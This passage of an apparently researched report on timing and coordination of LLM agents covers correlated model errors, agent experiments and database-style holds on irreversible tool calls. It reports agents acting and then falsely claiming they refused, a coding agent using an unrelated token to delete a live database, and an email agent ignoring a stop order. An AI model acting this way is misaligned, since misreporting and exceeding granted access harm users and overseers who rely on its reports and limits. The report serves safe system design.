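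Qi measures accuracy by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let τ₁ be the precision of each agent's private signal and τ₂ the precision of what it observes while waiting. A direct measurement adds τ₂ to the precision of the agent's estimate of r, while watching others adds τ₁τ₂. Watching therefore adds more precision when τ₁ is above 1, that is, when the standard deviation of the private errors is below 1. The next table gives the remaining error when τ₂ is 1.

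| Standard deviation of private errors | Remaining error after watching others | Remaining error after a direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.89 |

When agents are better informed, a small change in conditions moves more of them across their cutoff for acting. The share that acts then changes more sharply, so a count with the same amount of noise reveals more about the conditions.

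Once the count is put on a suitable scale, the formula treats noise in the count as equal to the same amount of noise in a measurement. In practice, an operator has to compare the actual errors in the count and the measurement. The count is also informative only if the early agents chose to act. If the operator assigned them to the first wave, their switching reveals nothing about what they knew.

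### What similar agents can learn from one another

Qi's result also requires independent private errors. Suppose an agent watches nine others, each acting on a check with h = 0.9 and f = 0.3, and places its own order if at least six of them have placed theirs. With δ = 0.9, waiting is worth 7.05 if their errors are independent, close to the 7.2 it is worth when the agent learns the truth. If all nine reach the same result in half of the cases, waiting is worth 6.22. If they always agree, it is worth 5.4, the same as when the agent watches only one other.

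For n agents whose errors have an average correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent agents that would supply as much information:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This number never exceeds 1/ρ, however large the group becomes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more models like them could never raise the number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent models of the same accuracy.

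An agent that treats nine matching actions as nine independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident, because models often make the same mistakes. How much independent evidence the actions provide varies with the task and the models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten models used as judges were worth 3.51 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of them.

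These tests involve judgements and exam questions, not irreversible tool calls. Agents that act in different places may see different evidence, which would make their errors less correlated. A shared data source makes errors more correlated, since ten different models reading the same outdated dashboard will all be wrong about the same thing.

It is less clear how much an operator gains by mixing models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. But *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough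 numerical estimates, finds that models from one family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. Any two models' average errors on the same question had a correlation of about 0.65 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Using different models may therefore help less than using a different source of evidence.

Communication can reduce independence further. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) let up to thirty copies of a small model answer questions and then revise their answers after seeing those of the others. On difficult arithmetic problems, the thirty copies produced about as much variety as 1.8 independent agents, compared with about six when they revised without seeing one another's answers. On multiple-choice questions, the figure was about 1.2. This measure counts variety, so it also falls when copies agree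 on the right answer. But a separate measure, based on whether answers were right or wrong, also levelled off as the number of copies grew.

This means that when agents wait, the first few actions may carry most of the information. If three agents act on their own evidence and seven follow because they saw the first three, all ten actions together provide little more evidence than the first three. A feedback signal should therefore distinguish agents that acted before seeing the count from those that acted after seeing it. An operator can estimate the correlation in a small trial before deploying the whole group. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, results from teams of up to five predicted the effective size of larger teams of up to thirty with an average error of at most 12 per cent.

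Copies of a model learn little about the world from one another's actions, but they can predict one another's choices more easily. If a shortfall is possible only because agents are unsure whether the others will join, copies with the same instructions and evidence may not need to wait at all. Similarity can also cause collisions, because two copies that see the same duplicate files are likely to choose the same moment to delete them.

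## How language-model agents behave when they can wait

The economic models assume that agents wait when waiting is worth more than acting, and that they use what they learn in the meantime. Experiments published in 2026 test parts of this assumption on language-model agents. A brief literature search found none that tests all of it, which would require letting the agents act early or wait when the result depends on how many of them act. Most of the closest experiments either let agents choose when to act or make their results depend on one another, but not both.

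### A small reward now or a larger one later

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offered children one treat now or two if they waited. At each of 20 steps, an agent either takes one marshmallow, which ends the run, or waits. An agent that waits through all 20 steps gets two. The researchers ran the task 84,540 times with eight models, all from 2025 or earlier. In half the conditions, agents saw a summary of their peers' recent actions.

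Averaged over the conditions, 82.4 per cent of agents waited to the end. The larger reward for waiting was certain, so under the stated payoffs any agent that claimed early got less than it could have. About 6 per cent of agents claimed at the first opportunity, and after that about 0.7 per cent of the remaining agents claimed at each step, on average. At that rate, a third of them would act too early over 60 steps, so an agent that reconsiders an irreversible action every minute has many chances to make a mistake.

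The role assigned in the prompt strongly affected when agents claimed. At any given step, the odds of claiming were 8.65 times as high for an agent playing a child as for one playing an adult, and 5.6 times as high for one playing a senior. Without these roles, nearly all agents waited to the end. In the economic models, timing depends only on payoffs and information, but an operator's description of an agent's character may also change when it acts. Requiring agents to question themselves before deciding raised the odds of claiming by 10 per cent. The language models were probably also trained on text about the original test, in which waiting is well known to be the right answer, so they may wait less in an unfamiliar task.

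Seeing peers made almost no difference to how many agents waited to the end, which was 82.7 per cent when they could see others and 82.2 per cent when they could not. The peers' actions had no effect on an agent's reward and gave no information about it, so this result doesn't show that agents ignore feedback signals. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) finds that observed peers' choices predicted agents' own choices in every game it tested. Agents imitated their peers in every game except El Farol, where they avoided what their peers chose. In that game, a bar is worth visiting only if few others go.

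A fixed end date can also change behaviour. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. A single attack ends the game for everyone, much like an irreversible action taken by one agent alone. When the game had a fixed last period, every observed game ended in conflict. This fits the standard theory, in which an agent that expects an attack in the last period has a reason to attack in the one before, and so on back to the first period. These agents are rivals, so the result applies less directly to agents with a shared goal.

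### Knowing when not to act

An agent gains from waiting only if it holds back when it learns of a problem. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments with working tools. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or a conflicting record, means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero, and random guessing has an expected score of at most 25 per cent.

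Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5 per cent, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4. The average was 45.7. Models behaved correctly in 80.6 per cent of the tasks that called for action, but in only 59.1 per cent of those that called for restraint. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at refraining. Nor were models more careful when the task would change something, refraining correctly in 58.5 per cent of such cases, compared with 61.8 per cent when the task only asked for information. The economic models, by contrast, assume that an agent demands more certainty before an action it can't take back.

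In 115 runs, or 2.6 per cent of those that called for restraint, the agent acted and then claimed to have refused. This was much more common in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, at 10.1 and 8.6 per cent of their runs on tasks that would change something. The researchers consider it the most dangerous kind of failure because the agent does damage and tells the user that it didn't act. The false report could also mislead other agents. For example, if one agent erases the original customer records and reports that it declined to, another may delete the last copy. In a further 17.8 per cent of runs, agents held back without saying so, which would leave others unsure whether they were waiting, had declined or had failed. A feedback signal should therefore come from the record of tool calls instead of the agents' own reports.

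Many of these failures would have happened even with more time. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. Each model was acting alone and could have avoided the error by reading the instructions first. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only while the agent was working. In 74 per cent of the failures on these tasks, the agent went ahead after a tool had returned the warning.

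In the example of the order that an agent can't cancel, waiting for the fallible check was worth 5.4, compared with 4 for acting at once. If the agent obeys only 60 per cent of the check's rejections, which is about how often these models refrained when they should have, waiting is worth 4.68 and about half of its benefit is lost. A hold that cancels the order after a rejection avoids this loss because it doesn't depend on the agent's restraint.

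Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran each task once per model and relied partly on another language model to judge the answers. An AI system generated the tasks, though three human reviewers each rated between 94 and 98 per cent of a sample as well designed. The benchmark tests only single agents. It counts refusals and requests for clarification as correct, but does not count waiting to decide later.

### Delay that the agents did not choose

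In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), two agents played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The agents could change their choice every second for 60 seconds, but each change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a fixed delay. The prompt mentioned this delay and told each agent only to maximise its own reward. The researchers ran ten trials at each delay with GPT-5-mini and with Claude Sonnet 4, and measured cooperation in the last 20 seconds.

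Mutual cooperation was most common with no delay. It fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The researchers attribute the fall to cycles of exploitation and retaliation, which start when a moderate delay lets an agent profit from defecting before the other can respond. These cycles are less frequent at longer delays. A simple simulation produced the same U-shaped pattern. Its agents usually copied the other agent's last move and otherwise defected with a probability that grew with the delay.

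The short trials may explain part of the recovery. With a 20-second delay, a defection chosen at the start takes effect after 20 seconds and the response to it after 40, which leaves little time for a cycle to develop.

The delay here is latency, which no agent chose or could end. The U-shape therefore doesn't contradict Dasgupta's result that a moderate cost of delay works best for agents that can choose when to act. The agents also had a motive to exploit each other, and they could reverse their choices. Both had the same personality, highly agreeable but not conscientious, and agents with other personalities might respond differently to delay.

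The experiment shows how agents can misread a lack of retaliation. In a trial with a 5-second delay, one agent took it as a sign that the other was patient and willing to cooperate, and defected again. A deferral option might reduce such errors if agents used it to wait for the delayed information. Nishimoto and colleagues cite a proof that players can sustain cooperation despite late observation if they wait long enough before responding.

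### Copies that must choose without talking

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on how well copies of the same model match one another's choices, or differ when they need to. Each agent knew that the others ran the same model, and all chose once, simultaneously and without exchanging messages. Scores run from −1 for the worst joint result to 1 for the best, and 0 corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice.

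Some small models did well in two-player games that rewarded joint action. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9 in the stag hunt, where acting together brings the highest reward but acting alone is risky. However, three Gemma models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 when the two players had to choose different actions. If both agents earn 1 when their choices differ and nothing when they match, a score of −0.5 means that they differ only a quarter of the time, compared with half the time if each tossed a coin. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, the two models that the researchers accessed through commercial services, largely avoided this problem.

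The results support the concern that copies of the same model are prone to collisions, at least for some models. If two copies are each about to delete the same file, waiting may not help, because both may wait equally long. Giving each copy a different number and a rule, such as "the lower number goes first", would let them act differently.

In the stag hunt, pairs of copies seem less uncertain about each other's choices than the theory of global games assumes. However, every agent knew the exact payoffs and had no private signal to interpret.

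It is also unclear whether the advantage extends to larger groups. The researchers tested groups of four to six only with the eleven open-weight models, because testing the two commercial models would have cost too much. The game most like a shortfall was one in which two teams earned a reward only if enough members of each team chose the required action. Every model did better than the equilibrium when this game had two actions, scoring between 0.06 and 0.59, but scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.24 when it had three. In most of the other three-action team games, nearly all models scored below zero.

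### When reports of others' actions are wrong

The feedback signal in Dasgupta's model contains small, random errors. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied much larger, systematic errors. Groups of up to five copies of a model played a stag hunt for up to four rounds. An agent that joined the hunt earned 4 if enough others joined and nothing otherwise, while one that stayed out always earned 2. The agents decided in a fixed order, and each saw the reports of those before it. The software secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the reports and in the actions it carried out.

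In groups of five that needed at least three agents to join, the success rate fell from 97 per cent with one corrupted agent to 12 per cent with four. Most of this fall happened because the software reversed the corrupted agents' choices. If all five choose to join and the software reverses four of those choices, only one agent joins. Without the reversals, the agents' choices would have been enough for success 78 per cent of the time, even though misleading reports had influenced them.

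The agents' behaviour was close to the cutoff rules that global games predict. With these payoffs, an agent should join if it estimates the chance of success at 50 per cent or more. In a group of five that needs three to join, this means each of the others must be at least 39 per cent likely to join, assuming they decide independently. A cutoff rule based only on the share of earlier agents in the round that reported joining matched 83 per cent of uncorrupted agents' decisions, but only about 62 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. An agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to join if all the earlier agents had reported joining than if none had.

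This supports the assumption that agents respond to what others have done, but they may trust the reports too much. A rule that gave more weight to agents whose past reports had matched the outcome fitted only slightly better, at 85 per cent. With four corrupted agents, the uncorrupted one averaged 1.44, less than the 2 it could have earned by never joining. But the prompt did not mention corruption, and agents were instructed to help the group reach the best outcome, which probably made them more willing to join.

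The study had no uncorrupted groups of five for comparison. Because the order was fixed, no agent could wait to see more reports, and one that stayed out could not join later in the round. This setup matches Dasgupta's assigned waves, not a deferral option.

### An agent's own uncertainty as a reason to wait

An agent with a deferral option has to recognise when it doesn't know enough to act. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty can be used to detect this. In their system, a small model proposes each action, and a larger one decides instead if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. They measure uncertainty by how evenly the small model spreads its probabilities over possible outputs, or by how low a probability it gives to the words it chooses.

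In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the small model Qwen3-80B, working alone, succeeded in 68 per cent of runs. Passing about 15 per cent of its decisions to GPT-5.2 raised this to 81 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. Passing decisions on at random gave 77 per cent, so much of the improvement came from using the larger model, not from choosing when to use it.

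Uncertainty is only a moderately accurate signal of error. The best measure was higher for an incorrect step than for a correct one about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. GPT-5.2 judged which steps were correct. If the uncertainty of correct and incorrect steps follows two bell curves of equal width, holding the most uncertain 15 per cent of steps would catch only about 27 per cent of the incorrect ones. Uncertainty measured on the model's written reasoning was less informative than that measured on its choice of action.

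Uncertainty may also rise too late to prevent an irreversible mistake. In ALFWorld, the system called on the larger model mostly late in a run, which the researchers attribute to uncertainty growing as the small model gets deeper into a failing attempt. An operator could add a hold when uncertainty is high, but low uncertainty is weak evidence that an action is safe. The system also passes a decision to another model immediately, so the results don't show whether uncertain agents would benefit from waiting for new information.

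### The experiment that is missing

The closest test of chosen waiting in a group is *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026). It uses The Mind, a card game in which players must put down numbered cards in ascending order without talking. A player with a high card should wait, which lets the others infer that the card is high. The language models chose between playing a card and waiting, and their partners, which followed programmed rules, counted each wait as one second. Some models played faster and more successfully than humans did in their most efficient games, though the paper advises caution in comparing the models' timing with that of other players. This suggests language models can coordinate by choosing when to act. But the game tests whether players act in the right order, and no player has to decide whether to join an action that may fail.

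An experiment on shortfalls could use the new message format from Dasgupta's model. Twenty agents would each run a service and could switch it to the format with one tool call, which would again reduce the agent's payoff by 0.3. Each agent would have its own test report on how many services the format needs, with errors independent of those in the other reports. Some groups would have to decide all at once, while agents in other groups could wait and then see either an accurate count of the early switches or only a notice once four services had switched.

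The table shows what the equations of Dasgupta and of Chamley and Zhou predict for very large groups with small private errors.

| Can agents wait, and what do they learn? | Benefit lost by switching late | Success threshold | Format that needs 50% of services | Format that needs 75% of services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to wait | – | 0.30 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Yes, accurate count | 0.35 | 0.21 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
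| Yes, accurate count | 0.05 | 0.27 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Yes, notice at 20% | 0.35 | 0.19 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Yes, notice at 20% | 0.05 | 0.82 | Fails | Fails |

The clearest test is the format that needs half of the services, when agents lose little by waiting. It should succeed with an accurate count and fail with a notice. The predictions for the other format depend on smaller differences between thresholds, so a group of only twenty may follow them less closely.

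Further groups could show why the results differ from the predictions. Some would have to wait for the same length of time, which would separate the effect of choosing to wait from the effect of the delay. Others would test the assumption of independence by mixing different models or giving all agents a report with the same error. Park and colleagues let waiting agents see which individuals acted early, and adding this feature could test whether agents give more weight to better-informed peers. The researchers should measure success from the tool calls and keep "marshmallow" and the names of other famous games out of the prompt.

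With 100 groups for each of the ten combinations in the table, the experiment would need at most 36,000 decisions. Bogdanov and colleagues ran more than twice as many trials, each with up to 20 decisions. If the notice at 20 per cent did not reduce success, the agents would probably be more willing to go first than their payoffs justify, and the economic thresholds would be too pessimistic for them.

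## Building a hold into tool execution

Agents often act when they should hold back, so an operator who needs an irreversible action to wait has to build the wait into the software that carries out tool calls. Most mechanisms for this come from database engineering, and one example is enough to compare them.

### Two agents and two replicas

A company runs two replicas, or copies, of a database. Agents A and B are both trying to cut costs, and each has instructions to shut down a replica if at least two are running. Shutting a replica down erases its data.

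1. A lists the replicas and sees two.
2. B lists the replicas and also sees two.
3. A shuts down replica 1.
4. B shuts down replica 2, and no copy of the data is left.

If either agent had finished before the other started, the second would have seen one replica and left it running. Database engineers call this kind of collision write skew. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) illustrates it with two transactions, groups of operations that a database treats as a unit. Each transaction checks that at least two doctors are on call and then takes a different doctor off call, leaving nobody on duty.

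A and B collide because each relies on a count that the other is about to make wrong. Giving each agent its own replica to manage wouldn't help, because they already change different things.

Delaying both agents by the same amount doesn't help either. If both request a shutdown at noon and the operator holds every shutdown for ten minutes, both replicas disappear at 12:10 instead of 12:00. Even if the agents list the replicas again after the wait, both see two at 12:10 and go ahead. The delay is useful only if it separates the agents in time or lets one of them find out what the other is doing.

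### Randomised waits and announced intentions

Random waits separate the agents in time. Each waits for a random period of up to W seconds, lists the replicas again and shuts one down if there are still two. Let g be the number of seconds between an agent's second look and the moment its shutdown takes effect. The company loses both replicas if the two waits differ by less than g, which has probability

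1 − (1 − g/W)².

With a maximum wait (W) of 60 seconds and a gap (g) of 2 seconds between looking and acting, the probability is 6.6 per cent. If the model thinks for 30 seconds between looking and acting, the probability rises to 75 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent with a 2-second gap requires a maximum wait of about 400 seconds, so each agent waits more than three minutes on average. The surrounding software should draw the random number, since copies of one model may choose the same number.

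Agents can learn of each other's plans by announcing them before acting. Each agent adds an entry such as "shutting down replica 1" to a shared record that numbers entries in order of arrival. It then reads the record and goes ahead only if at least one replica would remain after its own shutdown and all those announced earlier. If A's entry comes first, A proceeds and B withdraws.

The order of the steps matters because if the agents read the record before writing to it, both may find it empty and proceed. The rule for settling ties also matters. If the agent with the lower number always went first, B could announce its plan, find no other entry and start its shutdown. A could announce its own plan a second later and also proceed, because its number is lower.

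Announcing a plan takes little time, but nothing forces an agent to write an entry or to respect one. An agent that crashes after announcing a plan can also block the others until someone removes the entry.

### Locks

A lock makes the claim binding. A takes the lock, counts two replicas, shuts one down and releases the lock. B cannot start its count until A has finished, so it sees one replica and leaves it alone. The lock has to cover the count as well as the shutdown. If each agent locks only the replica it means to shut down, the locks never conflict and the company still loses both replicas.

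Many databases use two kinds of lock. Any number of agents can hold a read lock on the same item, but a write lock excludes everyone else. If A and B both hold read locks on both replicas, neither can get the write lock it needs, so they deadlock. The database has to cancel one of them. The data are safe, but the cancelled agent must start again.

Locks suit agents less well than ordinary programs because agents are slow. In *Position* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues point out that a model may think for seconds or minutes between tool calls that take milliseconds. If five agents each need the lock for three minutes, the last waits twelve minutes. An operator can shorten the wait by having agents think first and take the lock only for a final count and the shutdown.

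### Checking at commit

The alternative to locking, called optimistic concurrency control, is to let agents work freely and check for conflicts at the commit, when an action is about to take effect. Suppose A and B both request a shutdown. The software checks A's request, finds no conflict and carries it out. It then checks B's request and rejects it because the situation has changed.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) distinguishes several checks the software could make: whether anything has changed, whether anything the agent read has changed, and whether the condition for the action still holds. Some databases check only whether two transactions change the same item. The table compares these checks in the original case and in a case with three replicas, where agent C shuts one down while B is preparing to shut down another.

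| What the software checks before B's shutdown | Two replicas, A has shut one down | Three replicas, C has shut one down |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the replica B wants to shut down? | Allows it, and the last copy is lost | Allows it, safely |
| Has anything changed anywhere? | Refuses | Refuses unnecessarily |
| Has anything B read changed? | Refuses | Refuses unnecessarily |
| Are at least two replicas still live? | Refuses | Allows it, safely |

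The last check gives the right answer in both cases, but somebody has to write the correct condition in advance. The check on what the agent read doesn't require this, but it produces more false alarms when agents read widely.

The weakest check is common in practice. *Aurora DSQL* (2026) describes a production database that cancels a transaction only if another has changed the same data. The designers chose this partly because it cancels far fewer transactions. They advise customers to arrange their data so that any two transactions that could together break a business rule must change the same item. In the replica example, every shutdown could also update a single count of live replicas. A and B would then both change the count, and the database would cancel one of their transactions.

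Conditional requests have a similar weakness. An agent can send the version number of the object it read, and the server refuses the request if the version has changed. The web's If-Match header and Kubernetes, a system for running services across many machines, both support this. But B can send the correct version number for replica 2 and still delete the last copy, because replica 2 itself hasn't changed. The version number has to belong to something that covers both replicas, such as the number of replicas.

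The check and the action must also form a single step. If the software counts two replicas and then takes two seconds to carry out the shutdown, another shutdown can happen in between. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) therefore requires the result of a successful check to stay protected until the action takes effect. A specification by Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026), has a similar rule. The system must check and commit against the same version of the data, or check again if the version changes. It must also make a lasting record of the intended action before causing any external effect. Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues have not yet tested an implementation.

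### Preparing before committing

A single check may be impossible if the two replicas belong to different cloud providers, since neither provider controls both. Two-phase commit solves this by collecting promises before anything happens. A program called the coordinator manages A's request:

1. It asks provider 1 to prepare to shut down replica 1, and provider 2 to guarantee that replica 2 will stay up.
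2. Each provider checks whether it can comply, records its promise and replies. Both replicas are still running.
3. If both agree, the coordinator records its decision to commit and tells the providers, and provider 1 shuts down replica 1. If either refuses, the coordinator cancels the request and both providers drop their promises.

While provider 2 is bound by its guarantee, it rejects B's request to shut down replica 2. After A shuts down replica 1, B still cannot proceed, because provider 1 can no longer guarantee that replica 1 will stay up.

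If A and B ask at the same moment, provider 1 may promise A a shutdown while provider 2 promises one to B. Each provider then has to refuse the guarantee that the other agent needs, so both requests fail. The agents can try again after random waits. Randomness is much safer here than before, because bad luck now causes a delay instead of destroying data.

Two-phase commit needs an extra round of messages, and both providers remain bound by their promises if the coordinator fails before announcing its decision. Every service must also support a preparation step, so a service that carries out each command on arrival cannot take part.

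### Letting agents repair their own plans

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoAgent* that both standard methods suit agents badly. Locks make agents wait while others think. Optimistic methods usually abort and retry a task when a check fails at commit, which discards minutes of work. Agents also read broadly, for example by searching a whole code repository, so they run into more locks and more failed checks. Optimistic methods also normally keep changes in a private buffer until commit, but an agent repairing a live system has to see the effect of one change before choosing the next.

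CoAgent uses the model's judgement instead. Before the agents start, the software gives them a fixed order. They work at the same time, and their changes take effect immediately. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the software notifies the later agent, which decides whether the change matters and redoes only the affected steps. If two changes happen in the wrong order, the software undoes and reapplies them. To make this possible, each tool saves what it needs to undo its change before making it. For example, a tool that deletes a database first makes a copy.

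Some tool calls, such as those that send email or make payments, cannot be undone. CoAgent holds these calls until every earlier agent has finished, so it imposes a wait only where it cannot repair a mistake.

One test case involved a faulty update on a Kubernetes cluster. Agent A had to find and repair every service that used a bad software image. Agent B had to create a canary, a trial copy of one service that would later receive some live traffic. A listed the services before B created the canary. B then copied the bad image into the canary, and A repaired only the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary still had the bad image. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided this.

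Lyu and colleagues took five tasks from each of two existing benchmarks and gave each task a second agent that they designed to conflict with the first. They ran each of the ten pairs ten times under each method, using DeepSeek's v4 flash model.

| Method | Average speed compared with one agent at a time | Time in the canary case | Canary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 s | Correct |
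| No coordination | About 1.5 | 31.8 s | Wrong |
| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 s | Correct |
| Abort and retry | 0.93 | 63.7 s | Correct |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 s | Correct |

Without coordination, only 13 per cent of runs ended correctly. Locks caused 0.81 deadlocks per run, which removed almost all the benefit of working in parallel. Abort-and-retry caused 0.95 aborts per run and used 1.83 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as running one agent at a time, while CoAgent used 1.15 times as many. In the canary case, B took 6.4 seconds to correct the image after A's change, compared with about 29 seconds to abort and start again.

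These results come from pairs of agents that the researchers chose because they conflict. When conflicts are rare, abort-and-retry wastes much less work, so the comparison would be closer.

CoAgent's correctness was about 5 per cent below that of running one agent at a time. In five of a hundred runs, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. That error rate may be acceptable when someone can repair the result. In the replica example, B would learn that replica 1 was gone, but would delete the last copy if it misjudged the notification. An operator could use CoAgent for most of the work and still have the software count the replicas before any irreversible shutdown.

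### Whether capable models make this unnecessary

Yang and colleagues argue that designers of multi-agent systems should make concurrency control a priority, rather than expect capable models to resolve conflicts by talking to one another, as some developers do. They claim that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. If each pair of agents has an independent 1 per cent chance of conflict, the chance of at least one conflict is 36 per cent with ten agents and 99 per cent with thirty. They add that negotiation in ordinary language is expensive, and that nobody can audit or debug coordination that exists only in a model's weights.

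Many conflicts are harmless, and agents that work on separate material have few of them, which weakens the argument about numbers. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share data, where one agent can change the data while another is thinking. They cite a test of coding agents in which teams scored 63.3 per cent when each agent had its own copy of the files and 55.5 per cent when they shared one. A single agent scored 57.2 per cent, so adding agents helped only when each had its own copy.

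The canary case is stronger evidence that intelligence alone isn't enough. Lyu and colleagues note that every step was correct when the agent took it, and that a stronger model would have done the same. An agent cannot reason about a change it doesn't know about. A capable model that suspects another agent is working could ask before acting, but it would still need a reliable way to reach the other agent and settle who goes first.

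Lyu and colleagues expect better models to misjudge fewer notifications. In their system, the software detects the conflict and the model decides what to do about it. For actions that someone can repair, this division is probably better than a rigid lock or an unassisted conversation.

### Holding the effects of a whole task

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) addresses tasks whose steps are harmless alone but risky together. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues that may reveal the key.

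Cordon stages lasting effects, meaning it delays them until it can evaluate the whole task. File changes go into a separate working copy, where the agent can read them as if they were real. Messages and other external effects go into an outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce each change or message. At the end, it checks the complete task against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the operator's policy. It then either applies the changes and sends what it has approved, or discards everything.

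The researchers built 45 workflows that each contained a risky effect, and an ordinary agent committed the effect in all 45. The researchers' adaptations of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. On two benchmarks of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it on one benchmark, and 100 per cent in both conditions on the other.

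The average risky workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. With Cordon, including the wait for approval, it took 31.4 seconds when the policy was to approve every flagged action and 23.6 seconds when the policy was to reject them, because many runs ended early. Token use fell by 24 to 28 per cent across the policies. These savings come partly from cutting dangerous runs short, so they are a poor guide to Cordon's effect on time and token use in ordinary work.

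The tests cover risks within one task, not collisions between agents. If Cordon checked A's and B's tasks separately, using the list of replicas each agent had read, it could approve both shutdowns. To prevent this, it would have to recount the live replicas at commit, in the same step as the shutdown.

An outbox also has to survive a crash. If the software sends a payment and crashes before recording it, a retry could pay twice. Cordon gives each effect a unique key to detect repeats, and resends an effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. It cannot protect actions taken through tools it cannot observe, such as unsupported plugins.

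### Where the operator must enforce the hold

A hold works only if the agent has no other way to carry out the action. In the replica example, an operator could set a Kubernetes disruption budget, such as "at least one copy must stay available". Cloud Native Now's *Pod Disruption Budgets* explains that Kubernetes then blocks any eviction (orderly removal) that would exceed the budget. But according to the Kubernetes documentation, directly deleting a pod (a running unit of a service) bypasses the budget. If B has permission to delete pods, it can remove the last replica without triggering the hold.

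A similar gap led PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, to lose its database on 24 April 2026. The company was using the Cursor coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the live database. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as saying that a single request also deleted the backups.

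The hosting provider, Railway, already gave customers 48 hours to reverse a volume deletion made through the dashboard, but a deletion made through the programming interface took effect at once. A Railway employee had explained this difference in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, to a customer who lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the 48-hour window to its API, which it announced on 1 May in *Changelog #0288* (2026). Railway also recovered the data. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway now delays deleting backups too. He adds that the token gave access to the whole account, although Railway offers tokens limited to one project. A narrower token could have prevented the deletion even without a hold.

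No other agent's actions contributed to this mistake, so it was not a coordination failure. It is relevant here because a group of agents would have had the same unprotected route.

In the PocketOS case, the provider had built a hold but left one route around it. In a case from February 2026, the only hold was a sentence in the agent's instructions. Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks in a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the agent's context, shortening the record of the conversation to make room. In a post that Willison reproduces on his blog, Yue says the agent lost her instruction in the process.

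The agent began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop, so she ran to the computer to stop it herself. Goldman (2026) reports in the Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted her whole inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails, so it is uncertain how many were deleted. If the mail service had required a separate approval for each deletion, the loss of the instruction would not have mattered.

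### What an undo window leaves out

An undo window is a hold that the user barely notices. The service accepts the request immediately but delays the commit, in this example by 48 hours. In the replica example, the company could recover its data after both shutdowns, but the database would be unavailable until someone restored it.

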